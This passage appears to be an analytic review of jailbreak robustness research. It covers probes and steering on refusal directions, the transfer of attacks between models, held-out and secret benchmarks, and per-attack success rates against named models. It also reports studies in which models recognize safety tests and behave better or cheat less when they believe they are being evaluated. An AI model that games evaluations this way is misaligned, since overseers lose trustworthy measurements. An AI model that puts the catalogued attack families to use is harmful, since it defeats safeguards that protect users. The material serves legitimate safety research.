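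Wang and colleagues recommend treating a benchmark as a set of starting prompts plus the transformations that generate new ones. The evaluator would send fresh variants in each round and expect the developer to train on them. The evaluator could also withhold some successful attacks. If 200 variants work against a model, the evaluator might report 100 and withhold 100, matched for type of harm and spread over a range of distances from the reported ones. Suppose the updated model then refuses 98% of the reported attacks. Refusing 95% of the withheld attacks as well would suggest a broad repair, while refusing only 40% would suggest a fix largely specific to the reported attacks. Both groups would also need benign twins, harmless prompts that resemble the attacks, to detect over-refusal.

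Repeated testing gradually reveals what the evaluator is looking for. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation* (2026), analyze this problem for tests of ability, where a developer who knows which tasks count has no incentive to improve on others. Drawing tasks at random gives the developer a reason to prepare more broadly, but each draw also reveals some of the pool. If the evaluator shows k tasks in each of t rounds, their limit on the resulting loss grows in proportion to

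k × t ÷ (k × t + number of possible tasks)

With 400 possible tasks and 25 rounds, this value is 0.2 for four tasks per round and 0.67 for 32. Using fewer tasks per round reveals less but makes the scores noisier. Truong and colleagues show that the evaluator can limit the long-run loss by continually finding and filling gaps in the test. A safety evaluator would similarly have to keep adding new kinds of attack, because new variants produced by known transformations will eventually become predictable.

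### Whether partial understanding would look the same

Refusal can fall gradually with distance even if a model hasn't memorized its training prompts, because distant prompts may also be harder. They may be longer, more heavily disguised or more ambiguous, and a model with a general but imperfect ability to recognize harm would refuse them less often. All three models trained on the same 47 prompts, so the experiment can't separate a prompt's difficulty from its distance to the training data.

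Refusal rates might fall with distance from the training prompts because of the distance itself, or because the more distant prompts are harder. To test which, a tester could train one copy of the model on pool A and another on pool B, with the pools drawn from different regions of the embedding space, and then test both copies on prompts near each pool. The invented refusal rates below show what each explanation predicts if the prompts near B are harder.

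| Test prompts | If distance matters: trained on A | If distance matters: trained on B | If difficulty matters: trained on A | If difficulty matters: trained on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near A | 95% | 40% | 95% | 95% |
| Near B | 40% | 95% | 40% | 40% |

If distance matters, each copy refuses most often near its own training prompts. If only difficulty matters, both copies refuse less often on the prompts near B. Both factors may matter, and the table would show how much each contributes.

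Averaging over many test prompts could also produce a smooth slope even when the model always refuses one prompt and always answers the next, because some training prompts may protect a wide area and others a narrow one. The ten answers per prompt could help show whether this is happening. At a distance where the average refusal rate is 50%, the model might refuse about five times out of ten on most prompts, or it might refuse half of the prompts every time and the rest never. The second pattern would fit the theory's sharp boundaries better, although a definite but mistaken judgment about harm could also produce it.

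Even if distance matters, we still need to know what the model relies on. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021) developed a test for this, based on psychology research, in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*. A learner that follows a rule uses only the features needed to tell two categories apart, while one that relies on examples compares a new case with those it has seen, using all of their features, including irrelevant ones.

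Their design could be adapted to refusals, with harm as the feature that should matter and a disguise, such as a code, as the one that shouldn't. One copy of a model learns to refuse plain harmful requests and answer plain harmless ones. A second copy gets the same number of examples, but some of its harmless requests are in code. Both then face harmful requests in code, which neither has seen in its safety training. The measure is

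reliance on examples = (refusal rate of the first copy) − (refusal rate of the second copy)

A model that has learned a rule about harm should refuse equally often whether or not its training included coded harmless requests, because those requests don't change the rule. Its score should therefore be near zero. A model that relies on resemblance should refuse less often after training on coded harmless requests, since it was trained to answer every coded request it saw. The tester would first need to check that both copies of the model can read the code. Otherwise, the copy trained on coded requests might answer more often only because it learned to read them.

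In Dasgupta and colleagues' simplest experiment, small neural networks fell between the two kinds of learner, and larger networks relied more on examples. These networks were simple classifiers, so the result may not hold for language models. Ding and colleagues' fine-tuning on reworded harmless questions resembles the second kind of training, and its result is consistent with reliance on examples, but their study had no equivalent of the first copy.

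## Whether different attacks work through the same internal features

The success rate of a held-out attack doesn't show what went wrong inside the model. If every attack works by weakening the same internal signal that normally leads to a refusal, repairing that signal should protect the model even against attack families that weren't used to train the repair. But if role play, persuasion and encoded text each get past the model in a different way, a repair for one may do nothing for the others, and a good result on one held-out family is weak evidence about the next. Researchers have studied models' activations to find out which is true and have reached seemingly opposite conclusions.

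### Predicting which attacks succeed

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. That makes 10,500 attempts, but they report 10,800, which would fit if they also counted the 300 undisguised requests. They gave the prompts to five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and labeled the answers with HarmBench's judge. With one attempt per prompt, the median method succeeded on 2% to 26% of requests, depending on the model.

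They then trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether an attack would succeed. The probes used only the activations at the last token of the prompt, averaged over the layers, so they made their prediction before the model had written anything. The simplest was linear:

predicted chance of success = sigmoid(w · x + w₀)

Here x is the list of activations, w and w₀ are learned, and the sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Two other kinds of probe were small neural networks, which can also learn non-linear patterns. Half the examples were successful attacks, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

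When the training and test sets both included every attack method, the probes were more than 80% accurate for Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Ministral 8B, and at least 70% accurate for Gemma 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For the held-out test, the researchers trained probes on nine of the ten most successful methods and tested them on the tenth, repeating this for each method. Average accuracy was mostly under 70%, and often worse than guessing. The exception was Ministral, which the paper describes as having no safety fine-tuning. Its probes did consistently better on held-out methods. Kirch and colleagues concluded that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt.

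However, the drop in accuracy could have another cause. Suppose attack A succeeds 90% of the time and attack B 10% of the time, with equal numbers of each in the data. A probe that only detects which attack was used will be 90% accurate on these two, but it will fail on held-out attack C even if all three attacks work in the same way. Preventing this requires equal numbers of successes and failures within each attack, not just overall.

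For some models, the probes also had few successful attacks to learn from. The best method against Llama 3.2 3B worked on 14% of requests, or about 42 of the 300, and the median method worked on about six. Many more attacks succeeded against Ministral, which may be part of the reason its probes transferred better.

Detecting an attack is easier than predicting whether it will work. *BASIS* (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-8B to detect prompt injections. A probe trained on one of six types could also distinguish the other five from clean text. All six are forms of prompt injection, so this doesn't test transfer across very different families, but it shows that how well a probe transfers depends on what it predicts.

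### Changing the features to see what they do

A probe can predict success from a feature that has no effect on the model's answer. To test for this, Kirch and colleagues changed the activations in the direction the probe associated with success or failure. For the linear probe, they moved each activation h along the probe's weights:

h′ = h ± αw

where α sets the strength. A non-linear probe has no single direction, so they moved the activations in small steps that brought the probe's output closer to a chosen target:

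h′ = h − η × (gradient of the squared gap between output and target)

where η is the step size. They made these changes at every token in a middle layer, and chose settings that hardly affected the model's score on a general knowledge test.

On 100 harmful requests, pushing toward success at most nearly doubled the attack success rate. Pushing the other way reduced harmful answers, and doing so with the better of the two non-linear probes worked better than a short round of safety fine-tuning on the same data. That probe also had larger effects than the linear one in both directions, although it was only slightly more accurate. The features the probes found therefore influence whether a model complies.

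But the probes were trained on disguised requests, and the changes still affected the answers to the 100 undisguised ones, so at least some of what the probes found isn't specific to the attacks they were trained on. The researchers use "universal" to mean features simple enough for current probes to detect, and they say more complex shared features may exist. A direct test for a shared mechanism would derive the change from one attack and apply it to another.

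### Stopping one attack with a direction from another

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, ran this kind of test. They collected 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests, and calculated a direction for each type that worked well enough:

v = average of (activation with the jailbreak − activation without it)

They took the activations from a middle layer at the last token of the instruction for 282 requests. They then selected 20 successful examples of each type, so the success rate started at 100%, and subtracted a direction at every token while the model answered. As a control, they subtracted a random direction of the same length.

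The table gives the average success rates that remained, with one answer per prompt. The averages include each direction's effect on its own type of attack. The third column gives the rates when the researchers first removed the part of the direction related to harmfulness.

| Model | Jailbreak direction | Jailbreak direction without its harmfulness part | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
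| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |

Subtracting the direction for almost any one jailbreak stopped almost every other jailbreak. Even the direction for GCG, which adds strings of near-gibberish, worked against role play and other readable attacks. Adding the directions made models answer requests they would normally refuse, much more often than adding a random direction did.

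To find out what the attacks had in common, Ball and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the difference between activations for harmful questions and for harmless rewrites of the same questions. Successful jailbreaks shifted activations away from this direction in most models, though only slightly in MPT 7B. In the other three models, removing the harmfulness direction from the jailbreak directions made them much less effective, but they still worked better than random ones. Reduced harmfulness therefore seems to be a large part of what the attacks share, but not all of it. The size of the reduction also didn't match how often an attack succeeded. One persona attack worked on about 96% of requests to Qwen although it lowered the harmfulness signal relatively little.

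These results are strong, but they don't prove that the attacks work in the same way. Subtracting a jailbreak direction may simply make the model more likely to refuse anything, which would stop an attack however it worked. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) shifted activations to undo the effect of the fictional scenario in a role-play prompt. This made models refuse harmful requests more often, but it also raised refusal of matching benign requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and 87.4 in Gemma 2 9B. Ball and colleagues tested the side effects on general knowledge, where Qwen, the model with the most complete transfer, lost up to 16 points. They left other benchmarks for later work.

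The choice of attacks also matters. Ball and colleagues left out Base64 and ROT13, the encodings most likely to hide the harm from the model altogether. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) reports similar transfer in a model that reads images. Directions taken from different datasets gave success rates within 1.7 percentage points of each other, but every test used the same kind of image disguise.

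In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024), Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues argue that attacks generally work the same way, by removing the refusal direction, which they call the "refusal feature". When they restored this feature to the level it usually has on harmful requests, GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written jailbreaks largely stopped working.

They then trained models to refuse even with the feature removed, without showing them any of the four attacks. In Mistral 7B, PAIR's success rate fell from 69.7% to 21.8%, and that of human jailbreaks fell from 72.9% to 6.5%. Ordinary refusal training on the same data lowered them only to 43.4% and 15.3%. Both trained models answered 88.4% of harmless prompts that look harmful, so over-refusal doesn't explain the difference. PAIR's rates are for repeated attempts, not single ones.

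This is better evidence than steering alone, because a repair aimed at one feature also helped against attacks that weren't used in the repair. But some GCG prompts still worked on the repaired Llama 3 8B, often by making it answer in Italian or in slang. Earlier experiments showed that an English refusal direction can control refusal in other languages, but training against its removal in English evidently doesn't always protect the model when it answers in another language or style.

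### Recognizing harm and refusing it

A single refusal feature may combine a model's separate representations of harmfulness and refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues compared activations at the end of the user's instruction with those at the end of the whole prompt, after the marker that closes the user's turn. Requests grouped by whether they were harmful in the first set of activations, and by whether the model would refuse them in the second.

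To check whether harmfulness and refusal were different signals, the researchers asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from no to yes. Pushing them along the refusal direction mostly left the answer at no, although the same push could make the model refuse the request itself. Some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal remained.

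Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found that attacks differ in whether they weaken a model's harmfulness signal, its refusal signal, or both. In Llama 3.1 8B, a persona attack weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. PAIR, which rewords the request, lowered the harmfulness signal while the refusal signal remained active, yet the model still answered. CodeAttack, which hides the request in computer code, weakened both signals, so its prompts looked almost like harmless ones.

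The researchers then fine-tuned models on harmful requests paired with refusals, along with ordinary conversations, so that harmful requests would activate both signals together. The table compares this repair with ordinary refusal training on the same data for Llama 3.1 8B. PAIR again makes repeated attempts, so its row does not show single-attempt rates.

| Attack | Before | Ordinary refusal training | Linking harmfulness and refusal |
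|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 47.0% | 4.7% | 6.0% |
| Persuasion (PAP) | 65.5% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| Nested fiction (DeepInception) | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| CodeAttack | 35.0% | 45.5% | 29.0% |

Training the model to link the two signals nearly stopped three attacks that had worked in different ways. It also reduced refusals of harmless prompts that look harmful from 10.9% to 3.5%. But CodeAttack still worked on 29% of requests. Chua and colleagues explain that this training can only strengthen a signal that is already present, and CodeAttack prompts hardly activate either signal. Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern, and CodeAttack's success rate fell only from 41.7% to 34.0%.

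This fits the two causes Wei and colleagues proposed. Persona attacks look like competing objectives, since the model detects the harm but complies anyway, and CodeAttack looks more like mismatched generalization.

Role play also shows why two studies can seem to disagree about whether an attack hides the harm. Ball and colleagues found that persona attacks reduced harmfulness, while Chowdhury and colleagues found that role play largely preserved it. But they measured different quantities. Ball and colleagues compared a harmful request with and without its disguise. Chowdhury and colleagues compared a harmful request with its benign twin in the same disguise, and calculated how much of the original gap between them remained:

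share of the gap remaining = (disguised gap · plain gap) ÷ ‖plain gap‖²

where each gap is the difference between the average activations for harmful and benign requests.

Both findings can be true. Suppose the harmfulness signal is 10 for a plain harmful request and 0 for its benign counterpart, and role play changes these to 4 and −5. The signal for the harmful request has fallen by 6, but the gap between the two requests has only shrunk from 10 to 9, so the signal still distinguishes them even though it is lower for both.

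In three models, when role play turned a refusal into an answer, 75% to 80% of the gap remained at the request, but only 9% to 14% remained at the start of the model's response. When the model still refused, 26% to 30% remained at the start of the response. So the distinction was present at the request but mostly did not carry over to the start of the response.

Different parts of a single role-play prompt can work through different components of a model. Chowdhury and colleagues analyzed such prompts in Llama 3.1 8B. The fictional scenario acted largely through three attention heads in one layer, and undoing its effect on those heads reduced harmful answers by 56.2 percentage points. For the instructions after the request, the largest effect, 33.3 points, came from a different component in an earlier layer. We therefore shouldn't expect whole attack families to work through all the same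 components.

### The same attack on different models

Attacks developed against one model often work on another, which might also suggest a shared mechanism. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested 33 attack strategies on 313 harmful requests in 20 open models, with ten answers per prompt. It measured an attack's strength on one model by its average judge score, and counted the attack as successful on another model if the best of the ten answers scored at least 0.5 out of 1.

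They also measured how similarly two models represent text. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 other prompts with the closest activations in each model, and then calculated

similarity = (neighbor pairs found in both models) ÷ (neighbor pairs found in either)

If the two models share 60 of 100 neighbors for every prompt, the similarity is 60 ÷ 140, or about 0.43.

An attack's strength on one model always predicted its success on another fairly well when the two models were very similar, but only sometimes when they were less similar. The relationship was tighter for models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models were that large, which leaves 15 pairs.

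The researchers then made models more similar by training a student on a teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They added the student's own refusals of harmful requests so that it would keep refusing. When Qwen 2.5 14B was trained on Gemma 2 27B's answers, the similarity between the two models rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means that they shared about 59 neighbors in 100 instead of 44. Attacks that were strong against the student then worked better on the teacher, although the training data included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests. The same happened with two other pairs of models.

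Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit flaws in how models represent text, not just gaps in safety training. The training experiment supports a link between representations and transfer, but it compares the same attack on different models, whereas a held-out test compares different attacks on the same model. Two similar models could share 33 separate weaknesses, one for each strategy. Every attack would then transfer between the models, even though repairing one weakness would leave the other 32 in place.

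### How the findings fit together

The studies by Kirch and by Ball contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Different attacks may disturb the model in different ways and still depend on the same late step, where it starts to either refuse or comply. A probe trained on persona attacks might predict success from a weak refusal signal. It would then be wrong about PAIR attacks that succeed while that signal is active, which could explain some of the below-chance results. Steering could still stop both kinds of attack by acting on the shared step.

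Differences in the attacks and models probably aren't the whole explanation. Both groups took many of their attacks from Wei and colleagues, and both tested Llama 3.2 3B. In that model, Ball and colleagues' directions left 9% to 18% of previously successful attacks working, compared with 57% for a random direction. However, this test used only 50 examples from three types of attack.

The evidence so far suggests that attacks that leave the request readable, such as role play, persuasion and added strings, work through a partly shared mechanism. The evidence is much weaker for attacks that hide the request in code or an encoding. Ball and colleagues left out the main encodings, and the repair by Chua and colleagues was least effective against CodeAttack.

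A joint experiment could test this by using the same models, requests and attack families for every measurement. The families should include encodings and rare languages, and the tester should first check that the models can read them. Each family would need equal numbers of successful and failed attacks, so that a probe can't do well merely by recognizing the family. For every pair of families A and B, the tester would train a probe on A and use it to predict success on B. The tester would also derive a steering direction from A, apply it to B, and calculate

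selective effect = (rise in refusal of harmful requests in B) − (rise in refusal of their benign twins in B)

The invented refusal rates below show what could happen if A is role play and B is encoded text.

| Result of steering with the role-play direction | Harmful encoded requests refused | Benign encoded requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5% | 2% |
| The families share a mechanism | 90% | 4% |
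| Steering makes the model refuse everything | 90% | 88% |
| The families use separate mechanisms | 8% | 3% |

We couldn't tell the second row from the third by looking only at harmful requests. If steering has a large selective effect but the probe doesn't transfer, the two families probably reach a shared step by different routes. If both steering and the probe transfer, the routes are probably similar too.

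The tester should then fine-tune a copy of the model to resist only role play and measure how often it refuses encoded requests and their benign twins. Steering changes the activations directly, whereas fine-tuning may teach the model to resist role play in some other way, such as by recognizing its usual wording. Even if role play and encoding share a mechanism, the training will help the model resist encoded attacks only if it changes that mechanism.

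## Testing released models whose training data are unknown

To hold out an attack family, a tester must know what went into training. Researchers who fine-tune a model themselves know at least what they added, but outsiders who test a commercial model know very little about its refusal training. If the model refuses harmful requests in Morse code, its developer may have trained it on Morse code, on other codes, or on no codes at all. The refusal would be good evidence that robustness generalizes if the training included no codes, but would only show coverage if it included Morse code, and the tester can't tell from the refusal which is true.

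Publishing an attack makes this kind of testing harder, because developers can then train the next model on it. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language-model agents read papers about jailbreaks and write working code for the attacks. The system reproduced 30 attacks in an average of 28 minutes each, with success rates that differed from the published ones by an average of 5.7 percentage points. A developer could use such a system to produce training examples soon after a paper appears. If an attack works on one model but fails on its successor, the successor may be better at recognizing harm, or it may just have been trained on that attack.

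Outsiders can be sure that a model never trained on an attack if the attack is newer than the model. But a new attack may be a variant of a family that the developer covered in training. Testing a hosted model also sends the prompts to the company's servers, so the attack may not stay private for long.

A developer could remove much of this uncertainty by listing in the system card, the report that accompanies a new model, which attack families it trained on and which it deliberately left out. Without such a list, outsiders have to use substitutes for a held-out test.

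### Secret attacks from public sources

One substitute is to keep the test secret. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, from a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, doesn't disclose which attacks it uses or publish any finished prompts. It tests only models with openly available parameters, partly so that MLCommons can control who keeps the prompts.

This stops developers from training on the exact test prompts, but it doesn't hold out an attack family. MLCommons took every attack from published research, practitioners' reports or community submissions. The 264 harmful requests used in the attacks come from a public practice set. A developer that trained on the published jailbreak literature may therefore have trained on most of the test's attack methods without seeing the test itself. A good score shows that a model's robustness extends to new prompts, and perhaps to new variants of known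 attacks.

MLCommons gave each request to eight models, first in plain words and then disguised by 11 attacks, with one answer per prompt. The main measure is

resilience gap = (share of safe answers to plain requests) − (share of safe answers under attack)

Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% on disguised ones, an average gap of 7.57 percentage points. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points. Three of the five larger ones, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers to disguised requests than to plain ones.

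A negative gap is odd because a disguise doesn't make a harmful request less harmful. MLCommons suggests that these models may not have understood some prompts, that the judge may not have understood some answers, or that the models may have detected the jailbreak itself. Benign twins would show whether a model was reacting to the jailbreak instead of the request.

The results also differ by type of attack. Role play and templates drew unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and attacks that put the request into a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Encodings, direct orders to ignore the rules, and small changes to the text each succeeded between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time. MLCommons cautions that the low rate for encodings may mean some models couldn't read them. It publishes these rates only as averages over all eight models, so we can't see whether any one model resists some families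 but not others.

The judge also makes mistakes. On 859 answers labeled by people, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At those error rates, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of the benchmark answers even if all of them had been safe, but it flagged only 18.65%. Its false-alarm rate on the benchmark must therefore have been lower by an unknown amount, so we can't correct the published rates.

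This uncertainty affects the comparison between types of harm. For plain requests, the rate of unsafe answers ranged from 1.6% for violent crimes (three of 192 answers) to 20.3% for sexual content. Under attack, the rates for all 11 types of harm were between 14.8% and 22.7%. The models may have had especially thorough training on plain requests about violence, and the attacks may have bypassed it by disguising the requests. But if the judge wrongly flags many safe answers to jailbreak prompts, those errors would raise the rate for every type of harm and could produce a similar pattern.

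### Public requests and private attacks

Another substitute is to compare a model's results on public and private prompts. If the model has memorized refusals for the public prompts, it should do worse on the private ones.

The research project F41LUR3-F1R57 tried this on Arcee's Trinity Large Preview model. The public prompts came from AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests available since 2023. The private prompts came from six attack families that the project wrote in March 2026 and did not release. The attacks succeeded on 11 of 30 public prompts (36.7%) and 52 of 59 private prompts (88.1%).

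A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't show memorization, because the two sets aren't equally hard to refuse. The AdvBench prompts are plainly worded harmful requests. The private ones involve robots and other physical systems and hide the harm, for example by splitting it into steps that each look harmless. A model that had never seen AdvBench would probably also refuse more of the plain requests. The project calls the result inconclusive. It also tested one of Nvidia's Nemotron models with a different private set of 15 prompts and found the opposite, with a success rate of 43.3% on public requests and 0% on private ones. The choice of private prompts can therefore determine which set has the higher success rate.

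A later paper from the same project, Wedd's *Your Safety Benchmark Is Lying to You*, makes a much stronger claim. It reports success rates for Qwen3-8B of 15.3% on AdvBench and 98.3% on the private families, a gap of 83 percentage points. For Nemotron, now tested on the same private families, the gap was 33 points. Wedd therefore treats 33 points of Qwen's gap as the effect of harder private prompts, and attributes the remaining 50 to Qwen having trained on AdvBench.

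That subtraction would work only if exposure to AdvBench were the sole difference between the two models. Nobody outside Nvidia knows whether Nemotron trained on AdvBench too. More importantly, a model can learn to refuse plain requests in general without learning to refuse disguised ones. In *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, the smaller Llama model trained on plain refusals had an even larger gap between direct and persuasive requests, so ordinary training on plain requests is enough to explain a gap like Qwen's. Qwen's result is good evidence that its refusals don't extend to these private attacks, but it does little to show that Qwen memorized AdvBench.

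The measurements are also shaky. A keyword search decided whether each answer was a refusal, and Wedd argues that its errors cancel when the same model faces both sets. That holds only if the errors are equally common on both sets, which is doubtful when the prompts are so different. For a larger model, Qwen3.5, 11 of the 28 replies were empty, and the search counted them as harmful answers. Counting them as refusals lowered the success rate from 46.4% to 7.1%. The paper also gives Trinity's rate on the private families as 88.1% in one table and 56.7% in another.

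Publishing a prompt may even make models do worse on it. Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models went along with a well-known insider-trading scenario more often in its published wording, or in rewordings of about the same length, than in much shorter versions. Memorized refusals would have had the opposite effect. Length may explain part of the difference, but this result is still a reason not to assume that contamination always makes a model look safer.

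To make the two sets equally hard, a tester could write 200 plain requests, publish a random half of them, and wait for new models. Because chance decided which requests became public, the two halves should be about equally difficult, and

memorization effect = (success rate on the private half) − (success rate on the public half)

If a later model answers 20% of the private requests and 5% of the public ones, publication probably explains the 15-point difference. If it answers 5% of both, either it didn't train on the public half or what it learned there extends to similar requests. The tester should also run both halves on models released before publication, to check whether the random split made one half harder.

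This would only detect memorized requests. To test whether models memorize disguises, the tester would have to invent new attack families and publish a random half of those instead. That is far more work, and it means releasing attacks that might succeed.

### A low average with a few severe failures

Outsiders can also test a model on many attacks and see how much the results vary. If its robustness comes from training that covered particular attack families, it should resist some families almost completely and fail badly on others.

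Fang and colleagues ran their 30 reproduced attacks on ten models, using AdvBench requests and GPT-4o as the judge. They gave each attack its usual number of attempts, so some sent a single prompt, while others tried many or revised the prompt based on the model's replies. The table gives attack success rates for three of the models.

| Model | Average over 30 attacks | Lowest | Highest | Attacks with no success |
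|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.8% | 50% | 100% | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% | 0% | 94% | 6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.1% | 0% | 82% | 15 |

OpenAI has released newer models since, so the exact rates are out of date, but they varied widely between attacks on the same model. GPT-5.1 fully resisted TAP and an attack based on nested fiction, but two versions of an attack that obscures the request succeeded 94% and 90% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B had by far the lowest average attack success rate, yet an attack that makes the model work through a chain of decoding steps succeeded on 82% of requests, and one that presents the request as a crime report succeeded on 51.1%.

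The models also had different weaknesses. Attacks that wrap the request in code or another formal structure had an average success rate of 65.2% against GPT-5.1 but only 2.1% against GPT-OSS-120B. One of the attacks that nearly always worked on GPT-5.1 never worked on GPT-OSS-120B.

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, found similar variation in Google's recent open model Gemma 4 31B. They disguised 100 harmful requests in nine ways. For each prompt, they started the answer with the model's most likely first token, sampled about 100 continuations, and calculated the share that the judge counted as harmful. The rates below are averages of those shares, so they estimate the chance that a single answer is harmful, not the chance that at least one of 100 is.

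| Form of the request | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Plain request | 3.5% |
| Reworded as an academic or learning question | 63.3% |
| Past tense | 57.9% |
| Instructions not to refuse or apologize | 33.5% |
| Classical Chinese | 27.5% |
| Base64 | 8.5% |
| Required agreeable opening sentence | 7.6% |
| Injected agreeable opening to continue | 6.0% |
| Answer required in a structured data format | 3.0% |
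| Well-known role-play template | 1.4% |

Fixing the first token made little difference to the past-tense result. The rate was 58.4% when Zhou and Wang weighted the likely first tokens by how often the model would choose them. The judge matters more because it counted any attempt to comply, even a vague or incorrect one, so the past-tense figure may include harmless historical accounts.

The paper calls Classical Chinese a "low-resource language", but its attack differs a lot from the Swahili and Yoruba tests because Classical Chinese shares much of its script and vocabulary with modern Chinese, which large models generally handle well. The 27.5% is therefore weak evidence about languages that a model can barely read.

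Gemma 4 31B is also one of the three models with a negative resilience gap in the MLCommons benchmark, where it looked slightly safer under attack than without one. In this test, two simple rewordings raised its rate of harmful answers from 3.5% to about 60%. The two tests used different requests and judges, but the choice of attacks probably explains much of the difference. The well-known role-play template also lowered the rate in this test below that of plain requests. A tester who used only that template and the structured format would have thought Gemma 4 resisted jailbreaks almost perfectly.

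### Other reasons for uneven robustness

Uneven results are expected if a model's training covered some attacks and not others, but they can have other causes. Some attacks may just be weak. That can't be the main explanation in the tests by Fang and colleagues, because every attack, including those that failed completely against GPT-5.1, succeeded on at least half the requests to the less protected GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-3.5 Turbo also understood the attacks well enough to answer, so it's unlikely that GPT-5.1, a much more capable model, failed to read them. Gemma 4 may have failed to read the Base64 requests, however, so that result needs a comprehension check.

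Unequal numbers of attempts could exaggerate the differences, but they don't explain the success rates of zero. TAP makes many attempts at each request, yet it never succeeded against GPT-5.1.

A model can also fail on one attack family because it has learned something that conflicts with refusing. Fang and colleagues suggest that companies train commercial assistants to handle code, database queries and other structured requests reliably, which may make GPT-5.1 more willing to follow a harmful request in that form. This would be a case of competing objectives, and adding more attack families to the refusal training might not fix it. A separate filter could also produce uneven results if it detects only some disguises and the model itself resists none of them especially well.

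The evidence is mixed on whether models resist old, famous attacks and fail on recent ones, as we might expect if coverage is the explanation. GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, resisted TAP and the nested-fiction attack, both from 2023, and failed on an attack published in October 2025. But an attack from October 2024 still succeeded 78% of the time. On Gemma 4, the instructions not to refuse worked on 33.5% of requests and the injected opening on 6.0%, although both come from the same 2023 paper by Wei and colleagues. The past-tense attack still works on a model from 2026, although it has been public since 2024, along with a demonstration that fine-tuning can largely stop it. Developers may not have trained against a public attack, or may have done so unsuccessfully.

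Outsiders can learn more by rewording an attack that a model resists. If a model refuses every harmful request inside a famous role-play template, the tester can write new templates that use the same trick with different characters and settings, and check on a less protected model that they work as well as the original. If the success rate on the resistant model rises from 0% to 60% with the new templates, its resistance depended on the familiar wording. If the rate stays near zero, the resistance extends at least to new variants. The tester should also try benign twins of the harmful requests in the original template. These tests don't require access to the training data, but they can't show that a whole family was held out.

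### When a model recognizes a test

All of these tests assume that a model responds to a test prompt as it would to the same prompt from an ordinary user. That assumption is getting weaker. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports how often, in audit transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. This happened in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5, according to cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. cheema objects that the card gives little information about how this changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction.

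It isn't obvious whether models behave better in safety tests or in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behavior in safety tests and in similar real use. The models worked as agents on long tasks and had to decide how to respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

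Hsu and Arnesen then changed what the models were told. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the test's true purpose changed the results substantially, and telling them a false purpose changed the results substantially in the opposite direction. So the results seem to depend on what a model thinks the test is measuring.

These tasks weren't jailbreaks, but the finding suggests a particular problem for refusal tests, whose purpose is easy to guess. A model that recognizes a harmful request in a famous jailbreak template as a test may refuse more often than it would in ordinary use, which would make the measured attack success rate too low.

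A small experiment on cheating shows that such an effect can be large. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior cut the cheating rate of Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but that of the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single task. The added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, which may be why the result differs from the finding that merely mentioning an evaluation changes little.

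Open models can recognize tests too. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that the lab Neo Research found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both had negative resilience gaps in the MLCommons benchmark. Test recognition may partly explain those gaps, since a disguised request looks more like a test than a plain one does, but nobody has shown this.

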